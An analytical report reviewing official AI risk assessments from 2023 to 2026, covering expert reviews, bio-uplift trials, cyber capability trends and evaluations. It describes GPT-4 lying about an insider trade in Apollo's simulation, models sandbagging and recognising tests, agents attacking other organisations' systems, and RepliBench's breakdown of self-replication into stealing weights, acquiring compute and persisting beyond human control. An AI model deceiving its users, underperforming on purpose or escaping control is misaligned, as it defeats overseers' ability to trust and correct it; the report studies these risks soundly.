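More than 30 people wrote that edition, with Bengio as chair and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Subject specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

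The panel represents 29 countries, including China but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers. It gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text, so governments can object to a finding but can't remove it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This gives those summaries more political weight, but Bengio's team can work faster and write more bluntly.

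Governments do influence the report in softer ways. AISI supplied nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat in 2026. The writers also leave policy recommendations to ministers. The report also has some of the ties among AI experts that affect other assessments. Apollo Research, one of the Taskforce's partners in 2023, supplied a writer, and RAND, Advai, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

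The rule on disagreement has kept the reviews honest but not very helpful to decision-makers. In May 2024, the experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Computer Weekly led with this split in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Almost two years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The range had hardly narrowed, even though the models had changed a great deal.

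### What the reviews wrote about cyber-attacks

The wording on cyber-attacks changed more. In October 2023, the discussion paper said frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", based mostly on the expectation that models would improve. It said existing models gave attackers limited help because the models often made things up or gave useless answers. Future systems "may" be able to carry out attacks on their own, it said. The security assessment was more definite, judging it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025.

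The interim report's headline findings in May 2024 were cautious about misuse in general. They listed disinformation, influence operations, fraud and scams as examples of how people could use AI to cause harm, but did not mention cyber-attacks.

In February 2026, Bengio's team reported that more evidence had emerged since the January 2025 edition that AI was being used in real cyber-attacks, including by groups associated with states. The report's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, added that criminals "actively use" general-purpose AI and could buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets. An AI agent also finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025.

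According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the 2026 edition concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In research tests, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

The language became more confident in both directions as evidence came in, as it should in a good review. But much of the evidence of real attacks came from AI companies' security teams. They can see how attackers use their products, but outsiders can't easily check what they report. Findings about what AI cannot yet do also go out of date quickly, especially at the pace of progress AISI was measuring on cyber tasks.

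A second figure in the 2026 edition shows how much such statements depend on the standard used. Bengio's team wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for the same month, but that figure is for tasks a model completes about half the time, a much lower standard than reliable success. A defender running a hospital network needs reliability and might care most about the half-hour figure, while the 12-hour figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again after every failure.

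### How the 2023 papers have held up

Some of the claims from October 2023 have come due, and others already look fairly right or wrong.

| Claim in October 2023 | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress would probably continue for several years | The length of software task that models complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | Right so far |
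| AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had done 80–90% of the work in a Chinese spying campaign, and in February 2026 long attacks still needed people | Right, but not by much |
| Open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | A 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI put open models about three months behind | Right, with a small gap |
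| New frontier developers could include Amazon and Apple within 18 months | A June 2026 list of the main developers has neither, but includes xAI and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Wrong companies |
| Future models might be able to tell a test from real use | By February 2026 this had become more common | Right |
| Governments would highly likely lack full insight into companies' progress | In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 before AISI had tested it | Right |

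The predictions were good on the general direction of AI but weaker on who would build it. A large omission was Chinese developers, who now supply many of the strongest models that anyone can download. Some claims were too vague to score. For example, no outcome would have disproved the security assessment's warning that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

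*AI Disappoints* already looks out of date, although the scenarios still have four years to run and GO-Science never meant them as predictions. In that scenario, investors lost interest while AI struggled with complex reasoning, but outside funding for AI companies actually grew by over 200% in 2025. In June 2026, GO-Science replaced *AI Disappoints* with *Slow Burn*, because it thought AI was now unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". Even the lowest capability score in the new scenarios represents systems much more capable than those of 2026. The bottom of the range that GO-Science thought plausible in 2023 was therefore probably too low.

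*AI Disrupts the Workforce* is harder to judge. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees used it. Hiring had slowed for entry-level jobs and the jobs most exposed to AI, but GO-Science found little firm evidence that AI was the cause. *AI "Wild West"* was right about fraud and fake media, and Andy Burnham's statement that AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in November 2026 also fits. It was wrong about capabilities being only moderate and the market being diverse, since a few large companies still dominate the frontier.

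The other two scenarios have matched later events most closely. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, agents pursued their goals despite the damage they caused and took over other people's data and computers. By August 2026, METR was reporting on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In the scenario, such agents came from open-source developers later in the decade, whereas these came from one of the largest companies. *Knife Edge* described testers who could not tell whether a model was behaving well or had recognised the test, and Bengio's team now treats this as a practical problem. But *Knife Edge* also described governments cooperating on safety through the 2020s, which is hard to reconcile with the US government's request that companies withhold new models from AISI. GO-Science has since merged the two into a single scenario, *Take-Off*.

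### The case for present harms

Many critics think this work focuses on the wrong risks. AI systems already misdiagnose patients, spread fraud and produce sexual images of people without their consent. Researchers can count the victims of these harms, which they can't do for a model that doesn't exist. Experts and ministers have limited time, and work on loss of control leaves less of it for problems such as bias in hiring software. Speculative dangers are also hard to remove from an agenda, because no evidence about today's models can rule out harm from future ones. And AI companies may benefit from the attention, since talk of enormously powerful AI helps them attract investment.

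The government's own papers support parts of this case. GO-Science wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, quoted by Computer Weekly in 2024, urged leaders to deal with present harms such as bias while preparing for more powerful systems.

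The critics' best evidence came later, when bias disappeared from two of the main official sources on AI risk without anyone having to argue that it was unimportant. The January 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In 2026, Bengio's team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped those subjects. Bias had been removed from AISI's remit a year earlier.

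Defenders of the reviews can reply that some speculative harms soon become real. In 2023, an AI system that carried out most of a spying campaign was a projection, and in 2025 Anthropic reported a real case. Governments that had waited for proof would have had less time to prepare. The 2026 edition still covers fraud, non-consensual sexual images, unreliable systems and jobs. Bengio's team justified its narrower scope partly on the grounds that a new UN scientific panel on AI would look at broader questions. GO-Science also argued that measures against today's risks would be good preparation for some future ones, since officials learn which measures work.

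The reply is convincing for cyber-attacks, where the future harm is a worse version of a present one and many of the same defences apply. It is much weaker for bias, because a plan to contain a rogue AI agent does nothing for someone whom a biased system has refused a loan. Dividing the work between two bodies helps that person only if the other body does its share. Ministers could reduce the conflict by funding the two kinds of work separately, so that expanding one did not require cutting the other.

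### What an expert's probability is worth

A review is good evidence of what researchers have published and what experts believe. A minister can learn from one that specialists disagree about loss of control, or that more of them now accept a claim than did two years ago. This is useful because one adviser with strong views can easily give a false impression of the field.

The numbers in a review need more care. The discussion paper cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. This figure describes the researchers' opinions, since there are no past arrivals of human-level AI from which to measure a frequency. GO-Science found that the date by which surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2068. It also warned that such surveys often had small samples, poor questions and a biased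 choice of respondents.

Forecasters can earn trust by doing well on questions that are settled sooner. One common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The security assessment made at least three forecasts that can be scored this way. It gave about 30% to full automation of hacking by 2025, 15% to open models overtaking the best commercial ones, and 30% to a slowdown in AI development. None of these happened, so its score is (0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.09) ÷ 3, or about 0.07.

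That score looks good, but a person who knew nothing about AI and gave every change a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025. The best evidence that the forecasters could see a new danger coming would be a dramatic change that they expected and that then happened. Three correct forecasts of no change can't provide that evidence. For the most serious risks, such as permanent loss of control, the test may never come in a form that anyone could learn from.

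## Experiments prepared for the first summit and what later studies found

Experiments can add to what researchers already know or believe, which is what expert reviews collect. In *Second progress report*, Hogarth (2023) promised a research programme for the first day of the summit. The Taskforce's partners published two studies that autumn that can now be judged against later work. Apollo Research showed an audience of government, civil society and company leaders that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could break the law in a simulation and lie about it. RAND published early findings on whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack, and its final result three months later was much less alarming.

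### A simulated trader that lied

Apollo gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at an invented company. The simulation put the model under pressure to make money and then gave it an insider tip, which is non-public company information that traders may not legally use. GPT-4 also had information that management disapproved of insider trading. It could trade on the tip or ignore it, and afterwards it had to report to its manager.

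Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that GPT-4 made an insider trade and then lied about it in a closed simulation, with no real money involved. Apollo tried different degrees of pressure and found that the behaviour occurred "consistently". When the testers asked GPT-4 directly about the trade, it continued to lie.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to break the law or deceive anyone. Apollo explained that a model trying to be helpful may use methods that the people it is helping would not endorse. The demonstration showed that a model could deceive its own user without being told to, which an official could reasonably have doubted before. One clear case was enough to show this, however few times the testers ran the scenario.

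It is much weaker evidence about how common such behaviour is, because Apollo had built the scenario to bring it out. Suppose a model lied in 80 of every 100 runs of a test like this one. If one real task in 100,000 resembled the test, the model would tell this kind of lie in eight real tasks per million. If one real task in 100 resembled it, the figure would be 8,000 per million. To judge how worried to be, a minister needs to know how often real tasks resemble the test. That depends on how people use the model, which Apollo's simulation could not measure.

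Researchers can learn more from a scenario like this by changing one part of it at a time. In their technical report on the experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo varied the pressure on the model, the apparent risk of getting caught, and the instructions about insider trading. They also ran a version without the scratchpad in which GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. Such comparisons can help a developer decide whether to add a firmer instruction, but they all use one fictional trading scenario. The summit audience saw the demonstration months before other researchers formally reviewed the report and accepted it for a talk at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

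Apollo also concluded that increasingly capable and autonomous AIs that deceive their overseers could lead to a loss of human control. This may be right, but the trading test showed only that GPT-4 would deceive in one situation. It did not measure the abilities a later model would need to deceive people well enough, and for long enough, to escape their control.

### Looking for deception in ordinary test records

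The AI Security Institute (AISI) later looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test and so hides what it can do. Some models could sandbag when testers told them to, and research has found that they can do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. The search found no model that wrote about intending to underperform.

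When a count is zero, statisticians often estimate an upper limit on the rate by dividing three by the sample size, which here gives about one in 900. If the transcripts were a fair sample and the monitor caught every case, AISI could be 95% confident that sandbagging was rarer than that in its tests. It is doubtful that the monitor caught every case, because it searched for models that reasoned "out loud" about underperforming and could have missed a model that deliberately underperformed without writing down why. In a few transcripts, models identified the situation as a test and acted differently.

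Apollo's and AISI's results are compatible, because a model can lie reliably in a scenario designed to encourage lying and still almost never sandbag in routine tests. But both kinds of test have become harder to interpret as models have become better at recognising them. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. In July 2026 it wrote that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, and asked whether they were becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they predicted their grader would reward. If a 2026 model refused the insider trade, testers would struggle to tell which explanation was right. This is one reason unrequested behaviour outside staged scenarios has become such important evidence.

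### How RAND tested attack planning

RAND set out to compare people with and without a chatbot. It recruited 45 researchers, 27 of its own and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and put them in teams of three to play attackers. RAND wrote four scenarios, involving a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and another chatbot, LLM B. RAND assigned these tools to the teams at random.

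These twelve teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for an attack. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew how to use language models. RAND also added three teams to one of the scenarios to see how much prior knowledge mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. The third was made up of people skilled at *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to answer questions that its safeguards are meant to make it refuse.

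Eight experts judged the plans, four for biology and four for security. They scored feasibility from 1, for a plan that could not work, to 9, for one without flaws, and met for two days to discuss their differences before giving final scores. RAND then calculated each plan's viability as the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3, although the ordinary average is 3 for both. The formula makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

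### The preliminary report and the final one

RAND released its preliminary report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in October 2023, about two weeks before the summit. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that AI could produce concerning text about such attacks, and left the practical effect to future research. RAND wrote in its 17 October newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), that it still did not know whether chatbots posed a threat beyond the harmful information already online.

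Despite this caution, the trade-press article *AI Ramps Up Threat of Low Cost Biological Weapons* reported that AI might make such weapons "significantly easier" for terrorists to develop, and presented this as the finding of RAND's exercise. It also said that a weapon could cost as little as $100,000 with an AI's guidance. In RAND's final text, that figure is what it could cost a university laboratory to recreate a dangerous virus without AI.

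In the final report, published in January 2024, the internet-only teams had an average viability score of 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The 0.22-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan was good enough to count as satisfactory.

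The extra teams showed how much the choice of people mattered. The two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of all fifteen, even though both had a chatbot. The jailbreakers scored highest, at 5.24, but their chat logs suggested that this was because they read published research carefully. Also, only four experts scored their plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

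With twelve main teams, RAND's experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and their published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot. An improvement of 0.8 on a base of 3.5 would matter to a security service. They thought ten times as many teams would be enough to detect a difference of 0.22. This looks optimistic, because the sample usually has to grow with the square of the precision, which would mean closer to twenty times as many.

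The chatbots also had their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought using it might have slowed them down. The study was therefore a fair test of what the public could get from those two products in the summer of 2023, but it did not show what the same models could do with the safeguards removed.

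Mouton and colleagues cited the Taskforce's first report and wrote that they did not know whether the risk lay "just beyond" the frontier. The next generation of models might be able to help with attack planning, or the task might be so complex that it would always stay out of reach. RAND had tested whether the models of 2023 could help, but had not measured how far they were from being able to.

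### Whether the Taskforce commissioned the study

The public evidence suggests that the Frontier AI Taskforce drew on RAND's study but did not commission it. Mouton and colleagues reported that gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's own operating income funded the work. The final report also includes part of a chatbot conversation dated 16 August 2023, so the exercise was already under way three weeks before the Taskforce announced that it would engage with Mouton's team. The Taskforce may still have influenced the later stages or seen results early, but neither it nor RAND claimed this.

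Gryphon Scientific, which had its own contract with the Taskforce, was also connected to RAND's exercise. It supplied attackers and had ties to two of the eight judges. Two more judges worked at RAND, so half the judges had links to the organisations that supplied the teams. This did not necessarily change the scores, but judges from elsewhere would have been better.

### The lesson for interim findings

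RAND's two reports are consistent, because the first was about what chatbots would write and the second was about whether it helped. The second kind of evidence takes much longer to collect. A tester can get an alarming answer from a chatbot in an afternoon, but RAND needed a comparison group, eight judges and several more months to find out that the answer adds nothing to a web search. When a summit sets the deadline, the alarming evidence will tend to be ready first, even if the researchers are scrupulous.

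Readers could then make the opposite mistake with the final result. According to Walsh (2024), RAND concluded in January that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. He thought this might overstate the results, because the study looked only at planning. Someone with a good plan still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. In the report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

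A government could avoid much of this by asking that every interim report include a paragraph stating which comparison is missing, when the result is due, and what result would change the conclusion. In October 2023, RAND could have written that it had troubling transcripts, that scores for teams with and without chatbots would follow in the new year, and that equal scores would mean the transcripts mattered much less than they seemed to. A journalist could still have ignored the paragraph, but a minister's office would have known to wait for the scores.

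### What AISI found about chemistry and biology

Models had improved a great deal by the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Trends Report in December 2025. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022, models did clearly worse than the biologists. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61% of the available marks.

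Tests of practical advice gave similar results. AISI scored models' protocols (step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures) out of ten, and a score below five meant that at least one essential part was missing. Models began to pass that mark in late 2024, and AISI checked some of their protocols in a real laboratory. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. In mid-2025, models first beat experts at giving advice based on photographs of an experiment.

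These tests measure what a model can write. A government worried about attackers would be more interested in how much a model helps people without scientific training. AISI asked such people to write a protocol for viral recovery, a procedure for producing a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for people with a frontier model than for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

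Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, so roughly 54 in 100 would succeed with a model. AISI published the ratio without the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell how many more people succeeded with a model.

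AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers for this finding and no success rate for novices without a model, though it hoped to publish more later. Without that comparison, the finding doesn't show how much the model helped.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

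Two months later, a much more detailed trial appeared to point the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The volunteers worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

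The volunteers had five tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the three central tasks, before the trial, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

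Only 4 of the 77 people in the group with models finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was larger and statistically significant.

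Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data are also compatible with slightly lower success rates or with rates more than doubling. Volunteers with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more volunteers with models completed the step than volunteers without them. However, the researchers chose the combined estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had preregistered.

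The trial was also too small. Because so few people in either group finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The trial was an unusually direct check on experts' forecasts, and the large benefit they expected did not appear.

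Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the blind scoring and registered measure would have made it difficult to bias the result. AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, so it was sensible to take those precautions and disclose the connection.

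### Why the two results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Write an attack plan | Two chatbots from summer 2023, with safeguards | 0.22 points lower with a chatbot, not significant |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Write a laboratory protocol | Frontier models | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times higher |
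| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory tasks | Leading models from mid-2025, without safety classifiers | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

The main reason for the difference is that AISI's volunteers had to write instructions, while Hong's had to carry out the work. Language models are best at writing, and someone who copies out a good answer has done most of the task. In the laboratory, a person with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells look unhealthy. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description.

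By a rough calculation, if models had multiplied the odds of finishing Hong's central tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Even the bottom of AISI's range, 2.8 times, implies about 13. That is close to the most that Hong's data allow, since the upper end of the interval for the main measure would also mean about 13 people. The two studies are therefore difficult to reconcile if better protocols lead directly to better laboratory work, but they are consistent if a good protocol removes only one of several obstacles.

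Novices may also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the correct technical terms. An expert who gets a bad reply will usually notice and ask again, whereas a beginner may spend a week following it. This happened in the DNA assembly task. Models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, so people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. AISI had found the same weakness in its own tests. Models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but often failed to join them in the correct order.

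A lack of practice with AI is a more plausible explanation than safeguards. Hong's volunteers had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph, although AISI found models to be strong at advice based on photographs by mid-2025. Safeguards probably don't explain the result, because the models in Hong's trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, whereas refusals had hampered some of RAND's teams.

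The two studies also seem to disagree about whether heavier use helps. AISI's novices did better the more they used the model. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, as the estimated association was positive but very imprecise. Neither finding is strong evidence about the model's effect, because people who ask more questions may also be more determined and might have done better anyway.

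### Clearer results on persuasion

Human trials have given clearer answers about persuasion. The AI Security Institute measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to various models, and found that larger models changed people's minds more. Training a model to persuade had an even greater effect than making it larger, and small open models with this training could rival much bigger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Researchers can detect such effects because a conversation is short and nearly every participant gives a usable answer, whereas Hong's trial took eight weeks and nine people finished the central tasks. But a clear effect in a trial can still predict harm poorly. In another experiment by the institute, people who used a chatbot to research political issues were about as well informed afterwards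 as people who searched the internet themselves.

### What a newer model would change

Hong's volunteers mostly used models that are now well over a year old. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They expected people to get better at using AI, and noted that newer systems designed for biology made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and protocols.

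A better model would probably help most where bad advice was the obstacle. Few people completed the DNA task, which was required to succeed on the main measure. A model that reliably chose the right sequences could raise the overall success rate considerably, even if it didn't improve anyone's skill with laboratory equipment. Better advice from photographs or live video might also replace some of what the volunteers learned from YouTube. The physical work and the long waits while cells grow would remain, so a model twice as good at answering questions won't necessarily double the number of people who succeed.

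At the rate in the internet group, about 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the three central tasks. Hong's combined analysis put the ratio for those tasks at 1.32, which would raise the number to about 87, with a plausible range from 45 to 155. Those novices would have a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. Still, a government might consider even 21 additional capable people per 1,000 too many if each could cause an epidemic.

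Researchers at RAND have since expressed more concern than their colleagues did in 2024. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. This argument is compatible with the earlier null result because Brent and McKelvey examined newer models and asked a different question. A model may be able to guide someone through a process that the person could also have learned about online, so researchers still need a comparison group without the model to show uplift.

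Written tests can't fill that gap. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology tests were no longer informative about models. Recent models had improved mainly on the hardest tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models than Hong's trial found. But models were already beating experts on such tests before the trial began, and the novices in the trial still gained little from the models, so a high score alone should not persuade a minister that the danger is already present.

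Hong's trial ended on 22 August 2025, but the results came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026, after companies had released newer models. A government could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of tasks and the ethical approvals ready. It could then repeat the same trial with each major generation of models to learn whether the ratio of 1.4 was rising, which matters more for forecasting than its exact value in one summer. Such trials will always be slow and expensive, so between them the government would have to rely on automated tests of the models alone.

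## Repeated capability tests and what they predict

Automated tests need no volunteers or laboratory, so a government can run the same ones on every new model and see how fast the scores rise. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had done this for more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its Trends Report warned that the results "should not be read as a forecast". Ministers will find it hard not to read them as one, because a growth rate is useful mainly for predicting what comes next. By December 2026, enough new models had come out to check how well it did so.

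### How a series of scores becomes a trend

Testers first need a scale of difficulty that will still make sense when models are much better. AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. For cyber-attacks, it keeps a fixed set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

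Each model gets the same allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that would take an expert longer, so AISI can estimate the task length, in expert time, at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. This is the model's *time horizon*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. The model itself may be faster or slower than the expert.

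Under the AI Security Institute's earlier threshold of 50%, the best models went from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. That hour is not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, which reflects a stricter standard.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date, which assumes that the time horizon always takes the same number of months to double. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

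### What a doubling time implies

If the time horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. A one-hour horizon therefore grows in a year to about 2.8 hours if it doubles every eight months, and to about 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

After two years, the horizon would be 8 hours at AISI's slower November rate and about 34 hours at its faster February rate. For a model to do a task that takes an expert a 40-hour week, the horizon would have to double 5.3 times, which would take about three and a half years at the November rate and just over two years at the February rate. A three-year programme to secure hospital networks would finish six months before models could do such tasks if the November rate was right, or eleven months after if the February rate was right.

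To check whether one unusual model was driving the February estimate, AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, at which rate one hour would grow to between 5.3 and 7.6 hours after a year. The choice of starting date can matter more. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but only 5.7 months since 2024. One hour would grow to 2.3 hours after a year at the first rate and 4.3 hours at the second. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether results from older models still help predict those of future ones.

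METR's results for software tasks, which are broader than cyber tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Three groups using different tasks all found fast recent growth, which makes the finding more credible. But AISI and Lyptus both based their methods on METR's, and the groups test many of the same models, so any flaw in the approach would probably affect all three.

### The models of spring 2026

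Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better on AISI's tests than either doubling time implied. If Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes was typical of the best models in September 2025, the slower trend would give roughly 32 minutes eight months later, and the faster one about 52 minutes. Yet Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

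AISI could not measure how far the models had beaten the trend. A model that never fails the longest tasks could presumably manage longer ones, but the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell at what length the model would start to fail. AISI had also timed few experts on the six longest tasks, so the lengths of those tasks were uncertain.

AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two companies had made similar gains within weeks of each other, so the gains are less likely to be due to something peculiar to one company's training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI drew much the same conclusion.

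### Testing the parts of a dangerous act

Testers can't safely let a model attempt some of the acts that worry governments most. One is self-replication (a model copying itself to new machines), which ARC Evals specialised in testing. AISI therefore tested *precursor skills*, the separate abilities a model would need to carry out such acts.

AISI's *RepliBench* describes how the institute worked backwards from self-replication to the steps it requires, adapting a method engineers use to trace how a system could fail. A model would have to obtain a copy of its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there for a long time without people regaining control. AISI turned these four requirements into 20 families of tasks. It ran them in a closed environment, where possible with simulated versions of services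 such as cloud providers and payment companies.

The best model in the original study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report that it had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. It met the same standard on the hardest versions of nine families.

Requiring at least one success in ten attempts is a lenient standard. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 15 tries has about a 50% chance of meeting it. The standard makes sense for an act that might need to work only once, but meeting it doesn't show that a model is reliable.

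Models could rent computing power, handle cryptocurrency payments and copy weights past simple security. They failed the identity checks that financial companies use and struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running. AISI expected the identity checks to become easier for models soon, because image generators had improved since the tests.

The success rate across AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that progress was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at getting money and computing power but still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

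A model has to get through all four stages to replicate itself, so its worst stage matters more than its average. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that models are 60% of the way to replicating themselves. Even a model with a 60% chance at each stage would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts, if the chances were independent (0.6⁴).

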